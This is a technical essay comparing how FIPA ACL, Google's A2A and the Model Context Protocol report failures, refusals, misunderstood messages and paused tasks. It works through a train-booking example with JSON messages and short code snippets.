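A2A defines failure much more loosely. Google Cloud's wording, "has finished with an error", doesn't require an attempt, so an agent that crashed while loading the request could report a failed task. It also doesn't clearly require that the work is incomplete. If a worker agent buys a ticket and then crashes while emailing the receipt, the task has finished with an error, but the traveller has a ticket. FIPA's `failure` would be false in that case if the action was only to buy the ticket.

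In A2A, failed is a terminal state, so the task will not resume. This resembles FIPA's denial of intention, but it applies to the task rather than the agent. To try again, a supervisor has to create a new task, which it may assign to the same worker agent.

When an agent gives up halfway, it is hard to tell whether the task should count as failed or rejected, because an agent may reject a task after it has started. The wording of the two definitions suggests that the difference is whether an error or a decision ended the work. If the payment service goes down after the worker agent has reserved a seat, the agent should report the task as failed because an error ended it. If the agent notices at the payment stage that the fare is for first class, which its policy forbids, and decides to stop, rejected fits better.

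Many cases involve both an error and a decision to stop. Suppose the bank declines the card, and a worker agent built around a language model considers trying again but concludes that there is no point. Most developers would probably report this as `failed`, since `rejected` suggests that the agent objected to the job. But `rejected` also covers an agent that can't proceed, which includes one without a working card.

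A supervisor can use the label as a weak hint about what to try next. After a failure, the same request might succeed later, while a rejection more often calls for changed terms or a different agent.

### MCP's two kinds of failure

An MCP tool server can report an error in two ways. It can send a JSON-RPC error, also called a protocol error, in place of a result, or it can send a tool error, which is an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true. The application can pass the text of a tool error, such as "payment declined", to its language model just as it would pass a successful answer.

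When the server answers a call directly, the supervisor can tell the two apart by whether the response contains an `error` or a `result`. Tasks complicate this. They exist for slow work, where holding a connection open would be impractical. The server answers the call with a task identifier, and the supervisor then checks on the task at intervals by calling a method named `tasks/get`. Each answer includes a status, which under the current rules is working, input_required, completed, failed or cancelled. MCP's designers therefore had to decide which status a task should get if the tool ran and reported an error. They have changed the answer twice:

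| Text | Status after a tool error | Where the supervisor finds the tool's own message |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of October 2025 | Completed | The method `tasks/result` |
| Revision 2025-11-25 | Failed | The method `tasks/result` |
| Tasks extension, revision 2026-07-28 | Completed | The `result` field in the answer to `tasks/get` |

Bansal and Chang (2025) made the original proposal in *Tasks*. They defined a failed task as one whose "lifecycle itself encountered an error, unrelated to the associated request logic". A call that ended with `isError` would count as completed, and the supervisor would learn about the error from the result. This had a practical advantage, although they don't give it as a reason. A server could return a result only for a completed task, and had to answer a request for any other task's result with an error. If tool errors had made tasks fail, the supervisor could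 not have fetched the tool's message in the normal way.

Five weeks later, revision 2025-11-25 of the Model Context Protocol adopted the opposite rule. It defined a failed task as one whose request "did not complete successfully", explicitly including tool calls whose results had `isError` set to true. The specification doesn't explain the change. It also removed the practical obstacle by requiring servers to return the underlying result for a task in any terminal state, including failed. A supervisor could read "failed" in the status and then fetch the tool's explanation. The new rule also matched the ordinary meaning of "failed", which may have been the motive.

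The proposal for the current extension, *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), restored the October rule in stricter form. It forbids servers to use `failed` for anything other than JSON-RPC errors. Luca Chang also co-wrote the October proposal. Chang and McCaffrey justify the rule in one sentence, saying that it "maintains a strong separation between protocol-level faults" and other faults. They defend several other changes at length in their rationale, such as separating the reading of a task from the updating of it, but do not return to this one. They also leave it out of their list of differences from the 2025-11-25 version.

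The layout of the new messages may be another reason for the rule. Chang and McCaffrey removed `tasks/result` and put the outcome directly into the answer to `tasks/get`. A completed task has a `result` field, and a failed task has an `error` field that must contain a JSON-RPC error. A tool error is a result, so a failed task has no field for it. It is unclear whether the layout led to the rule or the other way round.

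### Does the separation help?

There is a good case for the current rule. An MCP task records the progress of a request, and the request is complete once the tool returns an answer, even one that reports an error. The rule also makes direct and delayed answers consistent. The server alone decides whether a call creates a task, so the same booking tool might answer one call directly and the next through a task. A supervisor can look for `isError` in the result in both cases. The Agentic AI Foundation presents the change as a clearer separation between protocol errors and task errors.

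Whether a task counts as failed or completed depends on how a developer wrote the server. Chang and McCaffrey illustrate a failed task with the message "Tool execution failed: API rate limit exceeded", where the tool had presumably called an outside service too often. The task is failed if the server returns this as a JSON-RPC error, but completed if the server catches the problem and returns it as text with `isError`. Either way, the obstacle is the same, and the sensible response is to wait and try again.

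A supervisor mostly cares about the job, but the status now describes the call. "Completed" is also a poor word for this. Chang and McCaffrey define it as "The request completed successfully" and add that this includes results with `isError` set to true. The extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, has the same definition. The official overview, also titled *Tasks*, states that the operation finished and that the `result` field contains the final output, but doesn't mention `isError`. A developer who read only the overview could easily take "completed" to mean that the tool had succeeded.

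### A failed booking with the status "completed"

The following shortened trace shows what can go wrong. The supervisor calls a booking tool:

```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": { "name": "book_train",
              "arguments": { "to": "Munich", "max_fare": 120,
                             "account": "P-17" } } }
```

The server expects the booking to take a while, so it returns a task:

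```json
{ "result": { "resultType": "task",
              "taskId": "t-81",
              "status": "working" } }
```

The tool reserves a seat, and then the bank declines the payment. The next time the supervisor calls `tasks/get`, it receives:

```json
{ "result": { "resultType": "complete",
              "taskId": "t-81",
              "status": "completed",
              "result": {
                "content": [ { "type": "text",
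                  "text": "Seat held. Payment declined. No ticket." } ],
                "isError": true } } }
```

Suppose the supervisor's code decides what to do from the status alone:

```
if task.status == "completed":  record_ticket()
if task.status == "failed":     try_another_agent()
```

The code records a ticket that does not exist, so nobody looks for another booking, and the traveller finds out at the station. To avoid this, the code must also check that `isError` is absent or false before it records anything.

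The `resultType` field in the answer can also mislead developers. Its value "complete" means only that this is a full answer to `tasks/get`, and the value is the same while the booking is still in progress. A developer who mistook it for the booking's status would record the ticket as booked at the first check.

The same code would have worked under revision 2025-11-25, because the server would have reported the status as failed and the supervisor would have tried another agent. Developers have to change their old programs, since the two versions use different messages and a server must answer a call to the removed `tasks/result` with an error. But they may well keep the two lines above, particularly as Chang and McCaffrey don't warn about this in their list of differences. Chang and McCaffrey suggest that software supporting both versions run the two flows side by side. Such software needs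 to translate the meaning of each status as well as its name.

Servers are also likely to differ in how they report failures. An older sample for the official Model Context Protocol C# developer kit catches any exception the tool raises, wraps it in a result with `isError` set to true, and stores the task as `failed`. The kit's newer documentation lists such results under `completed`. A developer who copies the older sample into a new server will break the current rule, although a supervisor that reads only the status will still correctly conclude that the task failed.

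Supervisors that leave the polling to a developer kit are safer. Chang and McCaffrey note that a kit can poll the task internally and return only the final result, so the calling code receives the same `isError` field as in a direct answer. The danger is greatest for code that reads task statuses itself, such as a dashboard, a billing system or a hand-written retry loop.

Each task has a time to live, after which the server may discard it, and the extension allows the server to mark the task as failed any time after that. If a bank takes two minutes to approve a charge and the task's limit is one minute, the supervisor could see "failed" when the traveller might still get a ticket. Bansal and Chang had proposed a separate terminal status, unknown, for when the server could not determine the true state of a task. Neither later version kept it, so MCP, like FIPA, has no label for a worker agent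 that doesn't know whether it succeeded.

### A declined payment that passes through several agents

These differences matter most when a job crosses more than one protocol. Suppose a supervisor gives the train booking to an A2A worker agent, which uses the MCP booking tool above. If the worker's code reads only the MCP status, the worker treats the declined payment as a success and marks its own task as completed. The supervisor then receives a completed A2A task with no `isError` field to check, and could discover the mistake only by looking for the ticket.

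If the worker agent checks `isError`, it can report the A2A task as failed and copy the tool's sentence about the seat into the status message. A worker agent that uses FIPA ACL would send `failure`, with the declined payment as the reason. It would also have to include the held seat in the reason, because the rest of the message would not contain that information. Sending `failure` would be accurate on the belief-based reading of "feasible", though perhaps not on the literal one, since the bank might have declined that card at any time.

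A language model that reads "No ticket" in the tool's answer would probably detect the problem whatever the status was. But the step that sets a task's final state is often ordinary code, which can only use the labels.

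## Messages that could not be understood or processed

A worker agent that refuses a task or reports a failure has understood the request. In the third version of the train booking, it doesn't understand the request because the price limit arrives in a format it doesn't recognise. FIPA ACL has a single reply for this, `not-understood`, while JSON-RPC, MCP and A2A use a range of error codes. The worker agent can only send these replies if it notices the problem. If it misreads the price limit without noticing, it will book the wrong ticket and report success.

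### FIPA's `not-understood`

An agent sends `not-understood` when it notices another agent's action, usually the sending of a message, but does not understand it. According to FIPA, this can happen because the agent has no code for that type of message, or because it is following a fixed conversation pattern and expected a different message. The reply contains the original message and a reason the agent did not understand it.

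In FIPA's example, one agent asks another whether a statement is true, and labels the statement's vocabulary (its ontology) as `www`. The second agent does not know that vocabulary, so it sends back the whole question with the reason `(unknown (ontology "www"))`. The first agent can then rephrase the question in another vocabulary or look for an agent that knows `www`.

The reply also indicates that the agent took no action on the message. This helps a supervisor that wants to try another agent because, unlike after a `failure`, there should be no side effects.

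FIPA requires the reason for not understanding a message to be a well-formed statement in the sending agent's language, and warns that the receiving agent may not understand it. A developer who wants to add a sentence for human readers has to wrap it in a term from the agent's vocabulary, such as `(error "message")`. FIPA expects a cooperative agent to try to explain the misunderstanding constructively, but can't guarantee that the explanation will succeed.

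A worker agent without a booking tool should send `refuse` if it knows the term `book-train` and `not-understood` if it does not. In the second case, the supervisor might get a more useful reply by rewording the request.

FIPA makes `not-understood` compulsory, presumably so that every agent can answer a message it can't handle. But an agent can comply without implementing `refuse`, so its developer might use `not-understood` for every request the agent turns down. A supervisor could then waste time rewording a request that was already clear.

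### What the formula leaves out

FIPA admits that it is impossible to capture fully what it means for one agent not to understand another. In the notation used earlier for `refuse` and `failure`, its attempt is:

```
not-understood (i, j, a, φ)  ≡  inform (i, j, α)

where α  =  φ ∧ (∃x) B_i ((ιe Done (e) ∧ Agent (e, j)
              ∧ B_j (Done (e) ∧ Agent (e, j) ∧ (a = e))) = x)
```

Here `Agent (e, j)` means that `j` performed the event `e`, and `ιe` means "the one event `e` such that". In this formula `a` is the supervisor's message, whereas in `refuse` it is the booking. The formula therefore means that the reason `φ` is true and that the worker agent has identified an event that the supervisor just performed and believes to be `a`.

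Neither claim involves a lack of understanding, so a worker agent that fully understood the request could satisfy the formula as long as it gave a true reason. The formula also lacks the `¬Done (a)` found in `refuse` and `failure`, so the assurance that nothing has happened comes only from FIPA's plain-language description. Developers should follow that description, since the assurance is the most useful part of the message for a supervisor.

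### JSON-RPC's error codes

JSON-RPC divides the same territory by how far the server got with the message. The JSON-RPC Working Group (2010) defines five general codes:

| Code | Name | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| `-32700` | Parse error | The text is not valid JSON |
| `-32600` | Invalid request | The JSON is valid but is not a proper request, for example because the method name is the number 1 |
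| `-32601` | Method not found | The request names a method that the server does not have |
| `-32602` | Invalid params | The method exists but the parameters are wrong |
| `-32603` | Internal error | Something went wrong inside the server |

Error codes such as "parse error" and "method not found" give a program more information than the label `not-understood`. A supervisor that receives a parse error should check the code that writes its messages, while one that receives "method not found" probably has the wrong server or an outdated list of methods.

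The response doesn't include a copy of the request, so the supervisor has to match the two by their identifier. If the message is too garbled for the server to read the identifier, it returns `null` instead. A supervisor with several requests in progress on one connection may then be unable to tell which one went wrong.

The supervisor may also receive no reply. JSON-RPC treats a request without an identifier as a notification, which the server must not answer, even with an error. If the supervisor omits the identifier by mistake, it will receive no reply whether the server booked the train or didn't have the requested method.

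JSON-RPC also does not guarantee that a request had no effect if it returns an error. A client can reasonably assume it had none after a parse error or an unknown method, but an internal error could occur after the server has reserved the seat.

Sometimes the supervisor cannot understand the answer. A FIPA agent can send `not-understood` about any message, including a reply. JSON-RPC allows errors only in responses, so a supervisor that cannot read a response has no standard way to report the problem. If a booking server returns a ticket in a form that the supervisor considers invalid, the server will count the train as booked, but the supervisor may book another.

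### MCP: errors for programs and errors for models

MCP uses the five JSON-RPC error codes and adds three of its own. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) lists these as a header mismatch, an unsupported protocol version and a missing client capability. The last, `-32021`, is unusual because it reports an inability of the client, which is the supervisor, rather than of the server.

An MCP client has to declare its capabilities with every request, and the server may not assume any others. Suppose the booking server needs the traveller to confirm the fare, but the supervisor has not declared that it can ask its user questions. The server must return `-32021` with a list of the missing capabilities. If the supervisor can ask the traveller, it only needs to declare this and try again. Otherwise it should look for a server that can book without asking, since any server that needs a confirmation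 will return the same error.

The other codes can be less precise. A request for an unknown tool gets `-32602`, the code for invalid parameters, because the method `tools/call` exists and the tool's name is one of its parameters. A request that lacks required metadata gets the same code. A supervisor that branches on the code alone can't tell whether to look for another server or correct its own message.

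In MCP, however, bad values for a tool's arguments now produce a tool error, just as a declined payment does. The developer fredericbarthelet (2025) proposed this change in *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors*. The earlier specification classed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool errors, which were hard to tell apart.

The proposal's example is a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. The tool's published schema can require the form dd/mm/yyyy but not a future date, so a model may send a past date that fits the schema. If the server answers with a protocol error, the client's code intercepts it and the model doesn't receive the explanation. According to fredericbarthelet, the AI code editor Cursor typically supplied the year 2024 when a user gave only a day and a month, and then repeated the same failing call three times. With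 a tool error, the model receives the message "Dates must be in the future" and can correct the year.

Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript SDK, advises developers to choose an error type based on who should receive it. A model can act on a tool error, while the application's code handles a protocol error. The guide claims that the model never sees a protocol error. The draft specification, however, allows clients to show protocol errors to the model, but describes them as less likely to lead to a successful retry.

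This arrangement helps the model but makes it harder for the ordinary code around it to tell errors apart. The booking tool returns `isError` both when the price limit is in the wrong format, before it has done anything, and when the payment fails with a seat on hold. Only the text of the result distinguishes the two cases, whereas a FIPA agent would have used `not-understood` for the first and `failure` for the second.

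### A2A's error categories

Google's A2A specification sorts errors into five categories:

| Category | Example | Sensible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | An expired API key | Supply valid credentials |
| Authorization | An attempt to open another user's task | Get permission, or stop |
| Validation | A required part of the message is missing | Correct the message |
| Resource | The task identifier does not exist | Check the identifier and the credentials |
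| System | A rate limit or a timeout in another service | Wait and try again |

The examples are Google's, but the next steps are inferred from the categories. Resource errors need particular care because Google recommends that servers give the same response for a task that doesn't exist and one that the supervisor isn't allowed to see, so that strangers can't find out which tasks exist. A supervisor that has switched to the wrong credentials might therefore treat its booking as lost and make it again.

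System errors carry a similar risk, since a timeout may come after the work has begun. A2A allows worker agents to recognise a repeated message by its identifier, but doesn't require them to. A supervisor that tries again should reuse the identifier, though the traveller may still get two tickets.

A2A also has nine named errors. These are the ones that bear most directly on inability:

- `UnsupportedOperationError` means that the worker agent does not support the operation, or some aspect of it.
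- `ContentTypeNotSupportedError` means that it can't handle a type of content, such as a price limit in a scanned document when it reads only text.
- `ExtensionSupportRequiredError` means that the supervisor has not declared support for an addition to the protocol that the worker agent requires.
- `VersionNotSupportedError` means that the worker agent does not support the requested version of A2A.

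`UnsupportedOperationError` covers only A2A's own operations, such as subscribing to updates. None of the nine errors is for an agent that can't do the kind of task requested, such as booking trains. A2A tasks can arrive as ordinary text, like "Book me a flight" in one of Google's examples, so there may be no operation name for the worker agent to look up. An agent that can't do the job would have to work that out from the text and reject the task.

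Software that handles both A2A and MCP must also keep their error codes separate. In A2A, `-32002` means that the supervisor tried to cancel a task that can't be canceled. In MCP up to revision 2025-11-25, the same code meant that a resource was not found. JSON-RPC leaves this range of codes to each implementation, so both uses were legitimate.

### Four bookings with a faulty price limit

Suppose the supervisor wants a return ticket to Munich for no more than €120 in total. Its request could go wrong in several ways:

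| What goes wrong | FIPA ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message breaks off halfway | `not-understood` | Parse error | Validation error |
| It names an unknown action or tool | `not-understood` | Invalid params | No specific error; the worker agent can reject the task |
| The price limit is in an unknown format | `not-understood` | A result marked `isError` | Validation error, if the worker agent checks the format |
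| The worker agent takes €120 to be the limit for each direction | `inform` that it has booked the train | An ordinary result | Completed |

In the first three rows, the worker agent or its software can detect the problem by comparing the message with something fixed, such as JSON grammar, a list of tools or a schema. In the last row, "a return to Munich for under €120" is grammatical but has two possible readings. The worker agent buys a ticket for €210 and reports that it has done what the supervisor asked.

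### Why a misreading goes unreported

An agent that misreads a request believes it has understood the request, so it cannot sincerely send `not-understood` and has no reason to ask for clarification. Adding more error codes would not help, because the agent would not know to use one.

Language models make this more likely than parsers do. A parser stops when a message doesn't fit its grammar, but a language model can find some interpretation of almost any text. It can also fill in missing details unasked, as Cursor did with the year. A wrong guess like that could easily escape notice. The tool caught the year 2024 only because it was in the past, and a wrong future year would have passed the same check. This is one developer's observation, and it doesn't show how often agents guess.

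Ordinary code can misread a message too. If a model writes 4 May 2027 in the American order, as 05/04/2027, a tool that reads the day first will book a trip for 5 April. The date has the right form and is in the future, so the tool does not return an error.

A2A even requires or recommends that agents carry on in some cases where they have not understood everything:

- An agent should ignore any field it doesn't recognise, so that older software can still handle newer messages. If the supervisor puts the price limit in such a field, the worker agent may book without a limit.
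- An agent that doesn't support the requested version of an extension should proceed without it, unless the agent itself has marked the extension as required. A supervisor that relies on an extension for spending limits should therefore check that the worker agent lists it.
- An agent must treat a request with no version number as version 0.3. A newer client that forgets the number will have its message read under the old rules.

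These rules make the protocol easier to upgrade, and ignoring an unknown field is often harmless. But the agent can't tell whether a field it doesn't recognise is decorative or sets a spending limit.

A supervisor is more likely to catch a misreading if the worker agent restates the job before doing it. FIPA's `agree` repeats the requested action, but an agent that copies the supervisor's words can still misinterpret them, so it helps more if the agent states its interpretation. An A2A worker agent could use the optional message on a working task to report "booking a return to Munich, up to €120 each way", and the supervisor could correct the limit if it reads this before the agent pays.

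## Pausing for input or permission

In the fourth version of the train booking, the worker agent could book the train but lacks permission to charge the project account. It need not give up the job, because the supervisor may be able to get the permission. A2A and MCP let the worker agent pause the task and ask for what it needs. FIPA ACL has no paused state, so an agent has to combine other messages for a similar effect.

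An agent that pauses a task puts it in an interrupted state. It still intends to finish the task, unlike an agent that refuses or reports a failure, but the supervisor has to act first. If the supervisor mistakes the pause for a refusal and gives the booking to another agent, the traveller could get a second ticket when permission arrives and the first agent resumes.

### Answering an A2A task that needs input

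A2A's input-required state means the agent needs more information from the user. In an example from Google, the supervisor sends "Book me a flight". The agent creates a task, puts it in the input-required state, and asks where the user wants to fly from and to. The supervisor replies "From San Francisco to New York" in a new message with the same task identifier. The agent can then continue the original task, so the supervisor doesn't have to repeat the request.

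A2A also groups related tasks under a context identifier. A message with only the context identifier can start a new task in the same conversation, so if the supervisor omits the task identifier, "From San Francisco to New York" could start a second task while the first stays paused. Omitting the context identifier is harmless if the message includes the task identifier, because the agent can infer the context from the task.

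The call returns when the task pauses as well as when it finishes, so code that treats every return as completion will go wrong. If an answer arrives after the agent has marked the task as failed, the agent responds with an `UnsupportedOperationError`.

### Asking for permission in A2A

A2A's short definition of auth-required mentions only authentication, but Google's examples are broader. They include an agent that needs an access token to call another service and an agent that needs a human to approve a destructive action. The missing permission to charge the account fits here, and the worker agent could respond:

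```json
{ "task": {
    "id": "t-52",
    "contextId": "c-9",
    "status": {
      "state": "TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED",
      "message": {
        "messageId": "m-2",
        "role": "ROLE_AGENT",
        "parts": [ { "text":
          "Found a seat for 104 euros. The owner of account P-17 must approve the charge in the finance system." } ] } } } }
```

The agent must explain what authorisation it needs, unless the two sides have arranged to exchange the details another way. In version 0.2.1, Google only recommended this. Neither version requires the explanation to include any particular facts. In its post *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents, gives a sample message whose whole explanation is "Restarting payments-api in production requires approval." The supervisor learns which action needs approval, but not who can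 give it or how the approval should reach the agent.

Some implementations supply more information. The *A2A In-Task Authorization Code Policy*, a component from the integration company MuleSoft, adds authorisation checks to A2A traffic and includes details of where to obtain the missing token. A2A's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets an agent request specific digital credentials during a task.

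Version 1.0 also changed how agents normally receive credentials. In version 0.2.1, the supervisor obtained them and sent them in its next message. Now the agent must arrange to receive them through a separate channel, unless the two sides have agreed otherwise. For example, the account's owner could approve the charge in the finance system, which would send a token straight to the worker agent without passing it through the supervisor or any other agent in between.

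A worker agent that receives the token this way may resume at once, without a message from the supervisor, so Google advises the supervisor to keep watching the task. Older software may still look for the token in a message. MuleSoft's component, which is for version 0.3.0, returns auth-required whenever the supervisor's message contains no token. A supervisor that arranged the approval elsewhere and then sent an ordinary message would get auth-required again.

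Developers can also mistake a paused task for one that has ended. The open-source agent framework AG2 raises an error when a task needs authorisation and lists it alongside the errors for failed, rejected and canceled tasks. Its documentation correctly describes the state as interrupted and advises developers to apply the credentials and retry. But code that handles all these errors the same way would abandon a booking that only needs approval.

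If the supervisor is working on a task for another agent, it can put its own task in the auth-required state and pass the request up. The request may eventually reach a person through a chain of paused tasks. As AGNTCY points out, that person can then consider both the goal they delegated and the action requested by an agent several steps below.

The protocol doesn't define what the person's approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. A working draft quoted by AGNTCY warns that a credential obtained during a pause does not automatically authorise later messages on the same task. If the owner approves a €104 ticket and the supervisor then asks for a return ticket, the worker agent should ask again unless the approval's terms cover the extra charge.

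### How an MCP task pauses

An MCP tool server can ask for input before or after it creates a task. To ask before, the server responds to the tool call with a result of type `input_required`, and the supervisor resends the call with the answers. To ask after, the server changes the task's status to `input_required` and lists its questions in a map named `inputRequests`.

Suppose the traveller owns the project account, so the booking tool needs only the traveller's approval. The next time the supervisor calls `tasks/get`, it receives:

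```json
{ "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "taskId": "t-82",
    "status": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "charge-1": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
          "message": "Charge 104 euros to account P-17?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": { "approve": { "type": "boolean" } },
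            "required": ["approve"] } } } } } }
```

The supervisor shows the question to the traveller and sends the answer under the same key:

```json
{ "method": "tasks/update",
  "params": {
    "taskId": "t-82",
    "inputResponses": {
      "charge-1": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "approve": true } } } } }
```

The server acknowledges the answer with an empty result, returns the task to `working` and charges the account. The supervisor keeps polling until the booking is complete.

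Chang and McCaffrey require `inputRequests` to contain every question that is still open. If there are several, the supervisor can answer some of them first, and the task stays paused until the rest of the answers arrive.

Each key must be unique for the life of the task. The supervisor may poll several times while the traveller thinks, and it receives the same question each time. It can compare keys to avoid showing the question twice. The server may acknowledge an answer before the status changes, so the next poll can still show the question as open. If the supervisor answers again, the server should ignore the duplicate.

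Unique keys also prevent a late answer to one question from being taken as the answer to another. Suppose the €104 seat sells out and the server asks about a €240 seat instead. If the server could reuse `charge-1`, a delayed "yes" to the €104 seat might count as approval for the €240 one.

### The earlier MCP version blocked the supervisor

Under revision 2025-11-25, a supervisor that received `input_required` had to call `tasks/result`, even though there was no result yet, to give the server an open connection for sending its question. The call then blocked until the whole operation finished, which Chang and McCaffrey describe as "a blocking trap". If an approval took two days, the supervisor might have had to hold the connection open throughout. With `tasks/update`, it can disconnect, wait for the traveller and answer in a separate call.

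The same revision also let servers report a pause as an error. If the user had to complete a step on a web page before the server could process a request, Model Context Protocol (2025) allowed the server to return error `-32042` with a list of the required steps. A supervisor that treated every error code as a failure would have abandoned a request that it could retry once those steps were complete.

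### Accept, decline and cancel

MCP's term for a question to the user is "elicitation". In form mode, the user fills in simple fields through the supervisor. In URL mode, the user opens a web page, and what they enter there bypasses the supervisor. Servers must use URL mode for passwords, access tokens and payment credentials. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, offers the same two modes (*Elicitation stabilized*, 2026).

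Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines three answers:

| Answer | What the user did | What the server might do next |
|---|---|---|
| `accept` | Submitted the form or agreed to open the page | Process the data, or wait for the user to finish on the page |
| `decline` | Explicitly said no | Offer an alternative |
| `cancel` | Closed the question without choosing | Ask again later |

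The distinction between `decline` and `cancel` affects whether the server should ask again. A traveller who clicks "No" has refused the charge, and repeating the question would be a nuisance. One who presses Escape, or whose browser fails to load, may still want the ticket. If both cases produced the same response, the server would risk either pestering someone who had refused or dropping a booking that someone wanted.

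A server needs to check more than whether the action is `accept`. In the form above, the traveller could submit `approve` as false, and the action would still be `accept` because they submitted the form. A server that checked only the action would then charge an account against its owner's wishes. In URL mode, `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check that they finished there before it continues.

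None of the three answers directly ends the task. `cancel` closes the question but leaves the booking open, while the separate method `tasks/cancel` is a request for the server to stop the booking. If the traveller declines the charge and there is no alternative, the server has to choose how to end the task. MCP has no label for refusal, so the task will probably end as `completed`, with a result marked `isError`.

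### Paused tasks have to explain more than ended ones

An MCP task in `input_required` must include a list of what it needs. When a task ends, a status message explaining why is optional. A failed task must still include its JSON-RPC error, although that could be as vague as "Internal error", and a cancelled task needs no explanation.

A2A is less consistent about requiring explanations. The worker agent normally has to explain a pause for authorisation, but no similar rule covers a pause for input. The worker could put a task in input-required without attaching a question, and the supervisor would know only that something was missing. Explanations for rejected and failed tasks are optional too.

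The stricter rules for pauses make sense if the aim is to finish this task, since the worker agent can't continue until someone knows what to supply. But a supervisor whose task has ended may need an explanation just as much. If the worker agent rejects the booking because it can't charge account P-17, the supervisor needs that explanation before it sends the same account number to another agent.

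### FIPA's conditional `agree`

A FIPA agent that lacks something can agree to a task on a condition. In the notation used earlier, the definition is:

```
agree (i, j, a, φ)  ≡  inform (i, j, I_i Done (a, φ))
```

The worker agent `i` tells the supervisor `j` that it intends to do the action `a`, with the condition `φ` true just beforehand. For the train booking, a shortened message would be:

```
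(agree
  :sender worker  :receiver supervisor
  :in-reply-to order-82
  :content "((action worker (book-train Munich 120 P-17))
             (authorised worker P-17))")
```

The worker agent can send this message sincerely even though it can't charge the account yet, because FIPA lets an agent intend an action it is still trying to make feasible.

This message is weaker than an A2A pause because it contains no request for the supervisor to act. The worker agent might be waiting for its own operator to authorise the charge. In FIPA's example of delivering a box, the place for the condition contains only a note that the order has low priority, so the supervisor can't treat what appears there as a list of things to supply.

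To ask for help, the worker agent has to send another message. If it needs a fact, such as the account number, it can use `query-ref`, which asks for a value, or `query-if`, which asks whether a statement is true. If it needs permission, it can send a `request` of its own:

```
(request
  :sender worker  :receiver supervisor
  :reply-with auth-1
  :content "((action supervisor (authorise worker P-17)))")
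```

The two agents have now swapped roles, and the supervisor can answer with any of FIPA's labels, including `refuse`. But no shared task record connects the question to the booking, so each agent has to store the fact that the booking depends on the reply to `auth-1`.

### Should missing permission be a refusal or a pause?

FIPA gives insufficient privilege as an example of when to `refuse`, whereas A2A has a paused state for it. Two worker agents that lack the same permission could therefore send replies that the supervisor has to handle differently. After a FIPA refusal, the supervisor can get the permission and resend the booking request, but the agent has not promised to keep the fare it found. After an A2A pause, the same task continues with the work already done.

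A pause is better if the supervisor can reach someone who can give permission. AGNTCY recommends connecting its access rules to A2A so that a tool call that needs approval pauses the task "instead of failing the call". If nobody will grant permission, pausing only delays the refusal, and the worker agent should reject the task. The worker may not know which case applies, because it can't see whom the supervisor can ask.

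### When the supervisor does not know the answer

Suppose the booking tool asks for the project's tax code, and neither the supervisor nor the traveller knows it. FIPA handles this well because an agent that doesn't know the answer to a question can sincerely send `refuse`.

MCP has no equivalent answer. `decline` would wrongly suggest that the traveller objected to the question. `cancel` is closer, because it already covers technical problems such as a page that didn't load, but it also signals that the server can ask again. If a supervisor automatically sent `cancel` each time, the server could keep repeating the question until one of them stopped. Neither answer normally includes content that could explain the problem.

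In A2A, the supervisor can reply in plain text that it doesn't know the tax code. A worker agent built around a language model may respond sensibly, for example by offering to book without an invoice. A program that expects a tax code might try to use the sentence as one. If the supervisor is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the question to that agent.

### When an agent answers a question meant for a person

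A worker agent may ask for approval specifically to get a human's decision. In A2A, every message from the supervisor has the role "user", even if a program wrote it, so "Approved" looks the same whether it comes from the account's owner or the supervisor's language model.

AG2's handling of input-required shows how easily this could happen. Its client passes the worker agent's question to a local function named `hitl_hook`, short for "human in the loop". In the example from AG2's *Advanced*, the function waits for someone to type a reply. A developer could replace it with a call to a language model, and the worker agent could not detect the change.

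In MCP, the method name of each entry in `inputRequests` indicates who should answer. `elicitation/create` is for the user, while `sampling/createMessage` asks the supervisor's language model to generate text. In its overview of the Tasks extension, Model Context Protocol tells developers to present the requests "to the user or model", so a developer might conclude that the model can answer either type. Chang and McCaffrey rule this out by requiring the supervisor to treat each entry as if it had arrived outside a task, so the traveller must still have the chance to review an answer before it goes out.

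The server can't enforce that rule, because the answer has no field for who gave it. For an expensive or irreversible action, it is safer to ask the person through a channel that the supervisor doesn't control. AGNTCY's approval system sends a notification to a registered device with the names of the calling agent, the called agent and the tool. An MCP server can use URL mode and check that the person who opens the page is logged in as the right user. This check is less secure if the supervisor can operate the traveller's browser.

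### When nobody resolves the pause

If the account's owner never sees the request, neither A2A nor MCP treats the missing answer as a "no". The task can stay paused until it times out, it is cancelled or the worker agent decides to end it.

Meanwhile, the railway may release the seat after twenty minutes. The task record would still correctly show that the worker agent needs approval, but approval would no longer be enough to get the ticket. If the owner approves the €104 charge two days later, the worker agent should check the fare again. If it has risen to €130, the old approval doesn't cover it, and the agent also has to go back to the supervisor about the €120 limit.

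A supervisor that crashes can also easily lose track of paused tasks. When an A2A supervisor restarts, it can list all its tasks in the input-required or auth-required state. MCP's Tasks extension has no such listing feature. Chang and McCaffrey removed it because servers could not always tell which tasks belonged to which caller. An MCP supervisor therefore has to save every task identifier itself, or a question may go unanswered without anyone noticing.

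Before a supervisor stops waiting for a paused task and books through another agent, it should try to cancel that task. Otherwise the owner could return from holiday, clear a backlog of approvals and restart the first booking.

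## When each reply may be sent, and what cancellation and silence mean

The meaning of a negative reply depends partly on when it arrives. If a worker agent sends FIPA's `failure` in answer to the booking request, the traveller has no ticket. If it sends `failure` in answer to an attempt to cancel, the traveller may well get one, because the agent could not stop the booking. A supervisor therefore has to track which message each reply answers. In the sixth version of the train booking, the worker agent stops answering, and the supervisor has to interpret the silence.

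### The FIPA Request protocol

FIPA publishes fixed conversation patterns, which it calls interaction protocols. In the one for requests, FIPA (2002) puts the messages in this order:

1. The supervisor sends `request`.
2. The worker agent decides whether to accept. If it does not, it sends `refuse`. If it does, it may send `agree`.
3. After accepting, the worker agent must send `failure` if its attempt fails or `inform` if it succeeds.

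Both agents put the same identifier on every message in a conversation, so a supervisor with ten bookings in progress can match each reply to its booking.

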